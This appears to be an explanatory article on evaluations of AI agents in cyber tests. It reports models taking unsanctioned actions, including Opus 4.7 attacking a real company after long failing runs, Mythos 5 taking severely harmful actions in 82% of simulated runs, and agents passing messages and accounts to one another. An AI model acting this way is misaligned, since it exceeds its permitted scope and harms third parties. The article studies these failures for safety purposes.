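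METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is reviewing both sets of incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI is sharing its transcripts too. An outside review is valuable partly because language models graded most of the outputs in Anthropic's experiments, and the researchers couldn't check all the grades by hand.

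### Why a few failures can't isolate the effect of length

Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Searches like these are a good way to find serious failures, but researchers can't tell from the failures alone how they differ from successful runs. A model's acknowledgement of real-world impact might also fall during long runs that end harmlessly, in which case the decline would be a poor warning sign. The 34 Mythos 5 runs without unsanctioned actions are a suitable comparison group for UK AISI. Asking the same question throughout those runs would show whether the decline is specific to runs with unsanctioned actions.

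The runs also weren't independent. One agent in the UK AISI challenge left public messages for others, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs had been independent, nine bad runs would put the underlying rate between about 11% and 35% with 95% confidence. Because some runs influenced others, the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs all attacked the same company, so they are closer to one case than to four.

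In all these runs, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the task. The agents were told to hack something, their usual cyber safeguards were off, and several of them had no working route to the answer. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company only after about 1,800 actions, but it had been failing at the task throughout. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 4% of its run, so that decision didn't require a long history, although a long history may have helped to keep the plan going.

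Changing the task without changing the length can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one replay, the researchers gave the research model a command for ending the exercise if its environment had broken, and promised not to penalise it. After its target shut down, the model used the command within four turns every time. When the researchers offered the command later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Being stuck seems to have been a major cause of the behaviour, and committing to a workaround seems to have made it harder to stop.

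Simulations let researchers collect many more runs. In Anthropic's recreation of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. However, whenever a model took such an action, its reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct this time. The automated auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

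Anthropic also couldn't tell from the transcripts why Mythos 5 was worse than other models. To investigate, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the model's training, with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that training can reduce the problem, but Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause.
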